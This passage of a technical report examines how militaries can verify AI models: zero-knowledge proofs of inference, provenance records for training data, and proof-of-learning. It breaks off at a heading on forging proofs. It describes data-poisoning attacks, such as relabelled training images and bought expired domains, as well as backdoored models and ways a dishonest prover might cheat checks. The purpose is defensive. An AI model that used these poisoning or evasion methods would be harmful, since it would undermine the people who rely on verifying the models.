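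Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack on SEV-SNP that requires physical access. In December 2025, AMD released firmware to block it on several server processors as an extra layer of defence. But AMD states in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no mitigation for an attack that makes two addresses lead to the same memory, as Battering RAM does. This may be because firmware can correct only the first flaw.

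A drone needs protection built into its hardware. For devices that require high security, Birkholz and colleagues mention chips that resist attackers who open the package, disturb the power supply or clock, inject faults, or infer secrets from radio emissions and power use. Designers can also put the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed connection for an interposer. Cases with sensors that erase the keys when opened are also common.

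The drone can erase a 32-byte key almost at once, far faster than it could erase the 100 MB of encrypted weights on its disk, which are useless without the key. The copy of the model in memory is not encrypted, so the drone also has to cut power to that memory or overwrite it. Instead of storing the key permanently in the TPM, ground crew could load it before each flight into memory that is wiped when power is lost. A drone that lost power in a crash would then no longer contain the key, but a drone that briefly lost power in flight could not reload its detector.

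Sensors can make the same mistake. If vibration sets off a sensor once in every 1,000 flights, a fleet that makes 200 flights a day will lose a detector about every five days. The designer can require two signals before erasing the key, such as an open case and a stopped engine, but an enemy who learns the rule will try to avoid triggering one of the signals.

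## Proving which model produced an output: zkLLM and its successors

A cryptographic proof of inference can show which model wrote a summary even if somebody has extracted a chip's attestation key. The organisation running the model, called the prover, publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each output it sends a proof that those weights, applied to the stated input, give that output. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer without holding the weights or trusting the prover's machine. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

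### Freivalds' check

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's arithmetic. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without repeating it. Suppose a prover claims that *C* = *AB*. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

If *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the correct *C* is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (11, 15), and *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* both equal (41, 93). If the prover changes the last entry of *C* from 50 to 51, *Cr* becomes (41, 94) and the check fails.

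The check misses this error whenever *r*₂, the second number in *r*, is zero, because the false *C* is wrong only in its last entry and *Cr* is off by (0, *r*₂). With *r* = (1, 0), for instance, both sides are (19, 43). A verifier who picks zeros and ones by tossing a coin will miss the error half the time, but 20 independent attempts cut the risk to about one in a million. Picking at random from two billion possible numbers cuts it to one in two billion in a single attempt.

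The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each in the ordinary way takes about 550 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 200 million.

The verifier must choose *r* after the prover has fixed *C*. A prover who knew that *r* would be (1, 1) could change the bottom row from (43, 50) to (42, 51), which still adds up to 93. To avoid exchanging messages for every layer, current systems compute *r* by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far, so the prover cannot learn *r* before fixing *C*.

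### Commitments, sumcheck and lookup tables

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to hold *B*, which in a model would be the secret weights. Later systems avoid this by turning the weights into a polynomial. The four entries of *B* become

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 5 + 2*x* + *y*

Setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 selects a row and a column and gives 5, 6, 7 or 8. The polynomial also has values at other points, such as *f*(3, 4) = 15. Changing the 8 to a 9 changes *f*(3, 4) to 27. A polynomial commitment lets the prover disclose one such value and prove that it agrees with the committed weights, without sending the weights.

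The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one of these values. The last entry of *C* is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The second row of *A* becomes 3 + *k* and the second column of *B* becomes 6 + 2*k*, where *k* is 0 for the first number and 1 for the second. The check runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 50 and sends the product polynomial, *g*(*k*) = 18 + 12*k* + 2*k*².
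2. The verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random *k*, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 128.
4. The prover opens the commitment to *B* at that point and gets *f*(5, 1) = 16. The verifier works out 3 + 5 = 8 from *A*, and accepts because 8 × 16 = 128.

A prover who claims 51 has to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13*k* + 2*k*². At *k* = 5 this gives 133, and the last step fails. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random *k* from a large range almost always exposes the false claim. A sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. In a real network, *A* holds the previous layer's output, which the verifier does not know either. The value the verifier needs from *A* becomes a claim about that layer, and the proof works backwards until it reaches the input.

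Between the matrix products, a model applies functions other than sums and products, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Provers handle these with a lookup table that lists each possible whole-number input beside its output, and prove that every pair they used is in the table. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) replaces six operations in one common function with a single lookup. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover from the company MoonMath.ai that makes about 108 billion lookups for one request of 4,096 tokens.

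A proof can check so many lookups at once by comparing sums of fractions. If the model looked up 3 twice and 5 once, the prover shows that 1/(*z*−3) + 1/(*z*−3) + 1/(*z*−5) equals 2/(*z*−3) + 1/(*z*−5) at a random *z*. A looked-up value missing from the table would have no matching fraction in the second sum.

All this arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which gives a dishonest prover another way to cheat. Modulo 47, for example, 50 and 3 are the same number, so a prover could pass off one as the other. Solberg's system prevents this by proving that every intermediate value stays within set limits.

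Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof discloses a few values that depend on the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. A headquarters that proved 500 summaries a day would reach that number in under six weeks. Zero-knowledge systems hide such values by mixing in random numbers.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, an early zero-knowledge system for language models, in 2024. Solberg reports that it took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove a run of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 on 2,048 tokens, after a one-time commitment of 986 seconds, and that its proofs were short. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe zkLLM as covering only parts of the computation, such as softmax. They were presenting a competing system, but if they are right, the 803 seconds excludes work that later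 systems include.

ZKTorch, from the University of Illinois, handles many kinds of model, including image detectors. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its proof size and verification time. The FlashProve and Sable figures come from their developers, but both teams have published their code, so outsiders can repeat the measurements.

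| System and model | Input | Hardware | Proving | Verification | Proof size | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, LLaMA-2-7B | 1 token | 64-thread server, 4 TB memory | 44 min | 100 s | 22.9 MB | Yes |
| ZKTorch, RetinaNet image detector | 1 image | Same | 14.7 hours | 20 min | 99 KB | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 223 s | 17 s per request | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
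| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 134.8 MiB | No |

FlashProve's speed works out at about 110 tokens a second, including the prompt. This is not its speed at proving new text, because by default each proof checks only the one token after the prompt. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to the speed. Proving is also faster because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

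Two other company claims are harder to assess. Gailly and colleagues, several of whom work for Lagrange Labs, report proving 86 tokens a minute for the language model Gemma 3, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds. The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second but has not released its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for GPT-2, an old and small language model, but describes this as a projection from tests on smaller networks.

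Progress has still been fast. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. By November, that was out of date for short inputs. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it ran on a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores.

Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as the same work in its developers' own software, and about 90 times as long as in a faster standard program. Help Net Security reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times for FlashProve.

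*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes verification as taking little compute and proving as the bottleneck. That is a fair description for a verifier who doesn't have the model's weights. A verifier who has the weights could rerun Sable's 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds on a GPU, a tenth of the time it takes to check the proof on one processor core.

### The 33 ms frame and the after-action audit

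RetinaNet, with 34 million weights, is close in size to the drone's detector. ZKTorch took 14.7 hours to prove RetinaNet's result for one image, about 1.6 million times the 33 ms allowed. Proving all 36,000 frames of a 20-minute flight on one such server would take 60 years. A GPU prover for detectors might be much faster. But the lowest overhead Solberg reports for any model is 17 times the running time, and at that rate a detector that runs in 30 ms would need about half a second per frame. The provers also need 100 GB of memory or more.

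An audit after the flight has no such deadline. If a strike depended on ten frames, ZKTorch could prove the detector's output on them in about six days, and an investigator could check the proofs in a little over three hours. The drone would have to save and sign those frames before anyone knew they mattered.

If Sable's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, each 4,096-token request to the headquarters' language model would take about 200 seconds to prove. An officer could read the summary at once and receive the proof later. One GPU could keep up with 200 requests a day by running for about 11 hours.

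### Rounding to whole numbers

Models normally compute in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the addition is done first, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so provers convert the model to whole numbers.

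The converted model behaves a little differently. Solberg compared the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original 16-bit one:

| Measure | Original | Whole-number version |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text | 5.151 | 5.580 |
| MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 88.6% | 88.0% |

The two versions chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. Image models may lose less. Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.46% to 76.04%.

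Small differences add up over a reply. FlashProve's version of Maverick chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If such differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Such a mismatch is therefore not evidence that anyone swapped the model.

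The headquarters therefore has to put the whole-number version into service, because proofs about that version would not cover the ordinary model's outputs. It has to test, approve and sign the whole-number version as it would any other converted model. The speed penalty is modest. Solberg's software generates text about as fast as a standard 8-bit version for a single user, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for 32 users at once.

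### What a valid proof leaves open

If someone adds a false vehicle to a frame before the detector receives it and the detector marks the vehicle, the proof is still valid because the committed weights do produce that output from those pixels. The proof is also valid when a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Because the proof covers only the committed weights, the military also needs evidence that they are the weights it tested. One way to get this evidence is to require proofs during testing and check them against the same commitment.

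Verifiers should also check exactly what a system proves. According to Solberg, if someone cuts a FlashProve reply short, it still verifies as a shorter reply, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should. In an intelligence summary, a missing last paragraph could matter more than a wrong word.

Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to verify the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security notes that the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. To set up ZKTorch, several parties must each contribute a secret random number, and if all of them colluded, they could forge proofs. ZKTorch also relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, while FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hash functions.

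### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A military that holds the weights can check outputs with less computation than a zero-knowledge proof requires. It can keep a second copy of the language model on a guarded machine, rerun some of the requests there and compare the answers. The operator of the main server must record each output before learning whether the auditor will check it.

If a fraction *f* of the outputs are false and the auditor reruns *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

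1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs are false, an auditor who reruns 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works well against an operator who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but an auditor who reruns 100 of 10,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of finding a single altered summary. The auditor can improve the odds by always rerunning the outputs that led to a serious decision.

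Rerunning 1% of requests adds about 1% to the computing bill, whereas proving every request multiplies the bill by more than 40 at Sable's overhead for Qwen2.5-32B. The military can rerun the model on all 36,000 of the drone's recorded frames in 20 minutes, compared with 60 years to generate the proofs on the same computer.

Floating-point rounding complicates the comparison because an honest rerun on a different GPU may produce slightly different words. A model that computes only in whole numbers avoids this problem. Another approach compares the numbers the network computes internally and allows a small tolerance. Solberg describes one such method, TOPLOC, which records a fingerprint of those numbers that a verifier with the model can check. MATS, a research training programme, lists another, Activation-DiFR, which needed only two output tokens to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights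 from the original almost perfectly. The tolerance may let through an attacker's changes if they are small enough to pass as rounding.

Recomputation requires trusting the second machine and whoever guards it. That is usually acceptable within one military, so proofs add little in that case.

### Proving something to an ally or a rival

The weights must stay secret when the verifier is another state. In June 2026, Help Net Security reported that arms-control methods do not work on AI models. The article's argument and examples match those in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

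Their main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, while Help Net Security mentions only an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and each side's experts could take the measurements themselves and compare them with an agreed standard. Model weights have no comparable physical signature. A model that would refuse an unlawful launch order and one that would obey it can be files of the same size, and Fujimoto and Benz add that research into the inner workings of networks cannot yet tell them apart.

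Nobody can measure a model's future behaviour from outside, but a zero-knowledge proof would let a rival check how the model answered specific scenarios. A state could commit to its model's weights, let the rival choose 1,000 crisis scenarios, and then prove how the model answered each one. The rival must choose the scenarios after the commitment, or the state could train a model to pass them. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 scenarios of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. With a more elaborate proof, the state could hide the answers and show only that none of them recommended a launch.

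Some secrets would still get out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier zero-knowledge systems do not hide a model's architecture, and neither does FlashProve. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. A separate limitation is that 1,000 scenarios are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

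A larger difficulty is that the state could prove the behaviour of one model and install another in its weapons. Nuclear treaties have dealt with a similar problem by counting missiles and bombers, which are easier to observe than warheads, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Inspecting warheads directly conflicts with secrecy, as inspecting weights does, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) stresses the need for methods that protect the design. But a warhead inspector stands beside the warhead, whereas a proof about a model can come from a data centre a thousand kilometres from the missile. Reading a digest from the missile's computer would help only if the rival trusted hardware that the other state owns and can open. Even then, the owner could load different weights after the inspectors left.

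Fujimoto and Benz's argument is therefore stronger for deployed weapons than for models in general. Help Net Security suggests starting with computing resources, which leave a measurable footprint. Monitoring them could limit how much military AI a state develops, but it would not identify the model in a given weapon.

Allies can avoid part of this difficulty because they see some of each other's outputs. If one country's drones supply detections to a joint command but the country will not share its detector, the command could test the detector against a commitment and then require a proof for every detection cited in a strike review. Other models installed on the drone would not matter, because their detections would have no valid proof. A proof takes 14.7 hours per image, so the command could use such proofs to review a strike but not to approve one.

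## Recording where training data came from: VAMP, C2PA and Atlas

A proof of inference ties an output to a set of weights, but it does not show what data produced those weights. The model's makers have to record that as they work. Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane proposed VAMP, a system for keeping such records, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a paper at the 2021 Military Communications Conference. They adapted it from AMP, which lets viewers check whether anyone has altered a photograph or video since its publisher released it.

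### Signed manifests that point to each other

VAMP requires a signed manifest for every object that goes into a model. For the drone's detector, these objects would be:

- the training and validation images, with their labels
- the training program, its libraries and the packaged environment in which it runs
- the finished model

The test images can have a manifest too. Whoever creates an object signs its manifest with a certificate from an ordinary certificate authority. Before training, the detector's maker checks the datasets and software against their manifests, as a recipient checks a model under OMS. After training, the maker signs a manifest for the detector that points to the manifests of the objects used to build it.

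Suppose another team then trains the detector further on desert images. The new model's manifest points to both the original detector and the desert dataset. An auditor can follow the pointers from the new model back to the first dataset, even if five companies did the work in between.

VAMP also records each manifest, or its digest, in an append-only ledger and provides a receipt, much like Sigstore's proof of a log entry. The ledger preserves the order of entries, so it would expose a supplier that signed a dataset after training the model and backdated it.

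Stokes and colleagues present VAMP as a way to prevent the poisoning of data, software and models by insiders or by anyone who intercepts files on a network. This works only for changes made after signing. If an insider relabels 500 tanks as trucks after the contractor has signed the dataset, the digests no longer match and the maker can stop before training. If he relabels them before then, the contractor signs the false labels and every later check passes.

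The researchers contrast hashing with statistical poison detectors, which raise false alarms and miss some attacks. Hashing is far more reliable at finding a changed file, but it cannot find poison that was in the dataset before anyone signed it. A statistical detector might, so a military has reason to use both.

The paper describes a design and a web service but reports no attack tests and no timings on a training dataset. Training software processes images in groups called batches, and engineers often try several batch sizes to find the best one. The paper notes that if the manifest contains one digest per batch, each size requires a new set of digests.

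### The C2PA guidance for datasets and models

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording the origin and editing history of photographs and videos. Stokes and colleagues offered their requirements as a basis for extending the standard to machine learning. C2PA published the extension in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which uses their classification of poisoning into three kinds and cites their paper.

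C2PA calls a signed record a Content Credential and calls the objects it refers to ingredients. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A maker can also issue a credential for each checkpoint, listing the previous checkpoint and the training data. A maker who later learns that bad data entered a run on its third day can use these credentials to find the last checkpoint from before then and restart training there instead of from the beginning.

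The guidance also covers tampering that digests of the image files alone would miss, such as changing the annotations, moving images between the training and test sets, or changing the order in which the model processes them. C2PA therefore suggests a credential for each part of a dataset. It has no guidance yet on how to describe several models working together, such as a detector that passes its results to a tracker.

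One example in the guidance is unsafe to copy because it uses SHA-1 to hash a file of weights. Researchers have known since 2017 how to make two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a dishonest supplier might submit a harmless model for testing and deliver a harmful one.

### Atlas, from dataset to deployed detector

A manifest written after the work is finished can describe work that never happened. Atlas, from Intel Labs, reduces this risk by making the records while the work is under way. In the design by Spoczynski and colleagues, a small program runs beside each stage of the pipeline, hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and signs a record at the end. For the drone's detector, the records would look like this:

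| Stage | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Digests of the images and labels received, the filtering and cropping applied, and the digest of the resulting dataset |
| Training | Digests of the dataset, starting weights and code; the settings; changes to the weights during the run; the digest of the finished weights |
| Evaluation | Digests of the weights and test images, and the results |
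| Deployment | The digest of the weights that arrived, for comparison with the approved value |

Each record also contains the digest of each input's earlier record. The training record therefore matches only one data-preparation record, so nobody can substitute a cleaner-looking one afterwards.

Before a stage accepts an input, a verification service checks that the expected party signed it and that its digest matches the approved value. The service then checks the record of how the input was made and follows the chain of earlier records as far back as the verifier's policy requires. If someone skipped the filtering step, the chain would be missing a record that the policy requires.

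Atlas runs each stage in a virtual machine protected by trusted hardware (Intel TDX) and signs the record with a key generated inside that machine. This makes it hard for a dishonest administrator at the company running the computers to change the images during the run or write a false record. It does not protect against physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which Spoczynski and colleagues exclude.

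GPUs, which are used to train most large models, are another weak point. The researchers acknowledge that GPU attestation was hard to integrate, and their prototype used TDX, which covers the CPU.

The transparency log protects the records after the stage has finished. Without it, a contractor could sign one history of a dataset for the buyer and another for an investigator. Atlas stores its records in an extended version of Sigstore's append-only log, so both would see the same entries. Atlas relies on the log's operator to be honest. A military could reduce that reliance by having the buyer and the contractor each keep a copy of the log's latest digest, so that one of them would notice if the operator rewrote an old entry.

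*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift towards this approach, from logs that an administrator can edit to records built from digests. Some of the designs it covers store the final digest on a blockchain. For secret work, a public blockchain has the same drawback as Sigstore's public log, so a military could instead use a private log run by several independent operators.

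The Atlas prototype increased training time by less than 8%, mostly because it had to generate manifests. A 100-hour training run would take less than 8 hours longer. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and they covered only the fine-tuning of two fairly small language models, so they are weak evidence of the overhead for a model as large as the headquarters one. All this work happens before deployment, so it uses none of the 33 ms the drone has to process each frame.

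### Showing that one image belongs to a million

An inspector may want to confirm that a particular image was in the detector's dataset without receiving the other 999,999. A Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses to hash weights, makes this possible. For a dataset of eight images, A to H, the contractor hashes each image, then hashes the digests in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH, and hashes those in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH. The contractor then hashes these two together to get the root and signs it.

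To show that image C is in the dataset, the contractor sends the image and three digests:

1. The inspector hashes C and combines the result with the digest of D, which gives CD.
2. The inspector combines CD with AB, which gives ABCD.
3. The inspector combines ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the signed root.

If C were not in the dataset, the contractor would have to find digests that lead to the signed root anyway, which is computationally infeasible.

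The proof for a dataset of eight images needs three digests because 8 is 2³. A dataset of a million images needs 20, since one million is just under 2²⁰ (1,048,576). At 32 bytes per digest, that proof is 640 bytes, while a list of all million digests would take 32 MB. Doubling the dataset to two million images would add only one digest to the proof.

The tree also removes VAMP's difficulty with batch sizes, because the training software can check images individually and then group them in any way.

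Some information still gets out. The inspector can infer from the twenty digests that the dataset has roughly between half a million and a million images. Someone who has a copy of an image could hash it and look for the result among the digests. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to record datasets bought for training language models, describes a way to hide a committed value by hashing it together with a random number. Doing this for each image would prevent this check.

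### Finding every model that used a bad batch

Suppose the military learns in June that the team that labelled 4,000 images delivered in March was working for an enemy. An investigator can search the log for every dataset containing those images, every model trained on those datasets, and every model derived from those models. The search might find versions 11 and 12 of the detector, a quantised copy of version 12 and the desert model. The military can ground the drones that carry them and go back to version 10.

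Without these records, the military would have to ask each contractor what training data it had used, or withdraw every detector made since March. Avoiding this is probably the best practical reason to keep the records.

The search works only if every step is in the log. Cropping an image gives it a new digest, so an investigator searching for the original digest will not find the cropped copy unless somebody recorded the cropping. The search also shows only where the batch went. The military would have to test version 12 to find out whether the batch harmed it, and the maker would have to retrain the model without the batch to be confident of removing its influence.

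### Wrong labels, missing data and false statements

None of these records shows that a label is right. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) tested what false labels can do to a model that identifies vehicles by sound. The study used about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne and changed the labels on 48 truck recordings to "car". The resulting model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

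The exact figures need confirmation because they come from one author's preprint about one small model. The model had only about 182 truck examples to train on, so the 48 false labels affected a quarter of them. In another test, Dahme reports changing 192 truck labels, which is more than he had. But his explanation of why overall accuracy hides the damage is sound. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so a model that misses all of them can lose at most about 2.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. The same applies to a drone's detector if only a few of its test images show missile launchers. An evaluator who scores each type of vehicle separately would notice the failure.

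Dahme proposes including each label in the Merkle tree, so that changing one label changes the root and stops the training. That is worth doing, but a compromised labelling company, which he counts among the possible attackers, could falsify the labels before anyone computed the root.

The records also cannot show that the list of data is complete. The root in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* binds the trainer only to the dataset that went into the tree, though the paper describes it as binding the trainer to the exact dataset used. The paper also says that its records do not prove that the trainer carried out the training correctly. A maker could record a million images and train on those plus another 10,000 that it never recorded. Atlas makes this harder by hashing what enters the protected machine, but the extra images could already have influenced the starting weights. *Training Witnesses*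 (2026) similarly notes that statistical checks of training data can usually show that a maker used certain data, but not that other data went unused. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore treats provenance as evidence of which datasets a maker was allowed to use, and relies on separate proofs to show which ones it did use.

The whole chain depends on the first signer. If a contractor signs a statement that a drone took an image over a training range on 3 May, the signature proves only that the contractor made the statement. A camera that signs its own images would give the contractor less opportunity to lie, but an enemy could still place a decoy in its view.

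### What government agencies recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on these problems with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors and owners of national security systems, among others. The advice itself, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), includes these measures:

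- Keep a signed, append-only database of where data came from and how it changed.
- Use quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets, and have each person who revises the data sign the revision.
- Store a cropped or resized image as a new entry and document the change.
- Verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails.

This is close to what VAMP and Atlas do, although the agencies do not require either system. The agencies also allow for deleting old material, which is awkward in an append-only database. One solution is to delete the images and keep their digests.

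On 6 March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued newer advice, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), jointly with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. It tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. It notes that hashes and signatures show whether data still matches what its source published, but not whether someone modified it before publication. It adds that methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation are still in development.

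According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the update added a recommendation that organisations quarantine outside data on an isolated system and test it for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to their own network. This testing could help a military catch some harmful data that has a valid signature.

### Sensor data of mixed classification

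A military dataset may combine public photographs of roads with secret drone footage. The NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a few thousand secret images could make the detector's results secret too. The record of where the data came from may also need protection, because a list of times, places and sensors could reveal where the military has been looking.

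A Merkle tree can help separate the secret images from the public ones. If the contractor puts all the secret images in one branch, a single 32-byte digest represents them in proofs about the public images. An inspector without clearance can check the public images against the signed root, and a cleared inspector can check the rest. Security officers would still have to approve releasing that digest.

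Tracing a bad batch is harder when networks are separated. Staff can copy an unclassified contractor's log onto the secret network, but the contractor can't see which secret models used its images. If the contractor finds a bad batch, it has to send a warning, and someone on the secret network has to search for the models that used it.

### Labels from contractors

The military can have a second company relabel a random sample of the images. If a contractor has falsified 5,000 labels out of a million, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Honest labellers also make mistakes, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of falsification. The military should look for the same error repeated, such as launchers labelled as trucks.

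A record of who made each label shows whether such errors come from one person. LIFEDATA, a system described in the literature review, stores successive versions of a dataset with its annotations and information about the annotators. If each annotator also signs their work, the military can remove one person's labels without discarding the contractor's entire delivery.

### Images from the web

Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its images. The NSA and its partners report that buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. The list's compilers can prevent this attack by publishing a digest of every image, if users discard any download that does not match.

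Images collected directly from the web have no compiler and no original digest. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to alter all of them. This works better for common objects than for a new enemy vehicle, which may appear in only a few photographs online. If an organisation cannot check such data properly, the agencies advise it not to use the data until better safeguards exist.

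A military that uses it anyway can hash and sign each image on arrival. The signature records which copy the military downloaded, which will help if someone later identifies the image as poisoned, but it gives no reason to trust the image.

### Models whose makers disclose no data

The headquarters language model probably began as a company's pretrained model. If the company does not disclose its training data, the record starts with the digest of a 140 GB file. The military might have a complete history of the 20,000 reports it used for fine-tuning, but those reports would be a tiny part of the model's training data.

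The NSA and its partners want the makers of such models to describe their data sources and certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. A company that never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign that certificate, because it covers only known compromises. The agencies also ask makers to explain how they filter their data and to provide evidence that the filtering works. A buyer would learn more from that than from the certificate.

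Tan and colleagues propose an automatic check that allows, quarantines or blocks each model depending on the evidence that comes with it. A model with no trustworthy history would go into quarantine for further scans and a human decision. They have not yet measured how well the check works or how many harmless models it would delay. A military that blocked every model with undisclosed data might have few large language models to choose from. It could instead accept such a model for summarising reports, where an officer can compare the summary with the originals, and refuse to use it for choosing targets.

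## Proving that a model was trained on the stated data: proof-of-learning and its attackers

A lineage record can show that a contractor signed a list of a million images, but the contractor could have trained on other images as well. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic check that verifies the signature on a training claim and its link to a particular model, but does not repeat any of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, and the new weights would still differ from the old ones.

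Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of the training. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a stolen model and to check the work of outside computers that a model's owner uses for training. Other researchers have since adapted the idea to check which data a trainer used.

### What the trainer records and the verifier repeats

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. For a proof-of-learning, the trainer saves:

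- checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals
- a list of the examples in each batch, in order, with a digest of those examples
- the settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights

The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment. The verifier then does the following:

1. It tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers drawn in the way the trainer states. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
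2. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment and repeats the steps with the recorded data and settings.
3. It measures the distance between its own weights and the next recorded checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance is within a tolerance.

To save computation, the verifier repeats only the segments in each epoch where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues expected a forgery to contain large jumps, which the verifier would find this way.

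The first test matters for the headquarters language model because the verifier can check only the later fine-tuning if the company that pretrained the model has no proof.

Checkpoints for the drone's detector need only modest storage, since saving one 100 MB checkpoint for each of 200 epochs takes 20 GB. Saving 10,000 checkpoints of 140 GB each for the language model would take 1.4 million GB.

### Why the weights never match exactly

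A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it adds the partial results can vary. Because of the floating-point rounding described earlier, a different order can give a slightly different total. The next training step starts from that total, so the differences accumulate.

Jia and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. They used a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models trained independently:

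| What the verifier repeated | Distance from the recorded weights |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with the software set to reduce random variation | 0.569 |

Repeating the whole training run with the same starting weights and batches still produced weights almost as far from the original as those of an unrelated model. One setting reduced this variation, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help with ResNet-50, a larger classifier.

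The verifier therefore has to check training in short segments and tolerate some error in each. Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but require the trainer to store more checkpoints.

### Forging a proof within the tolerance

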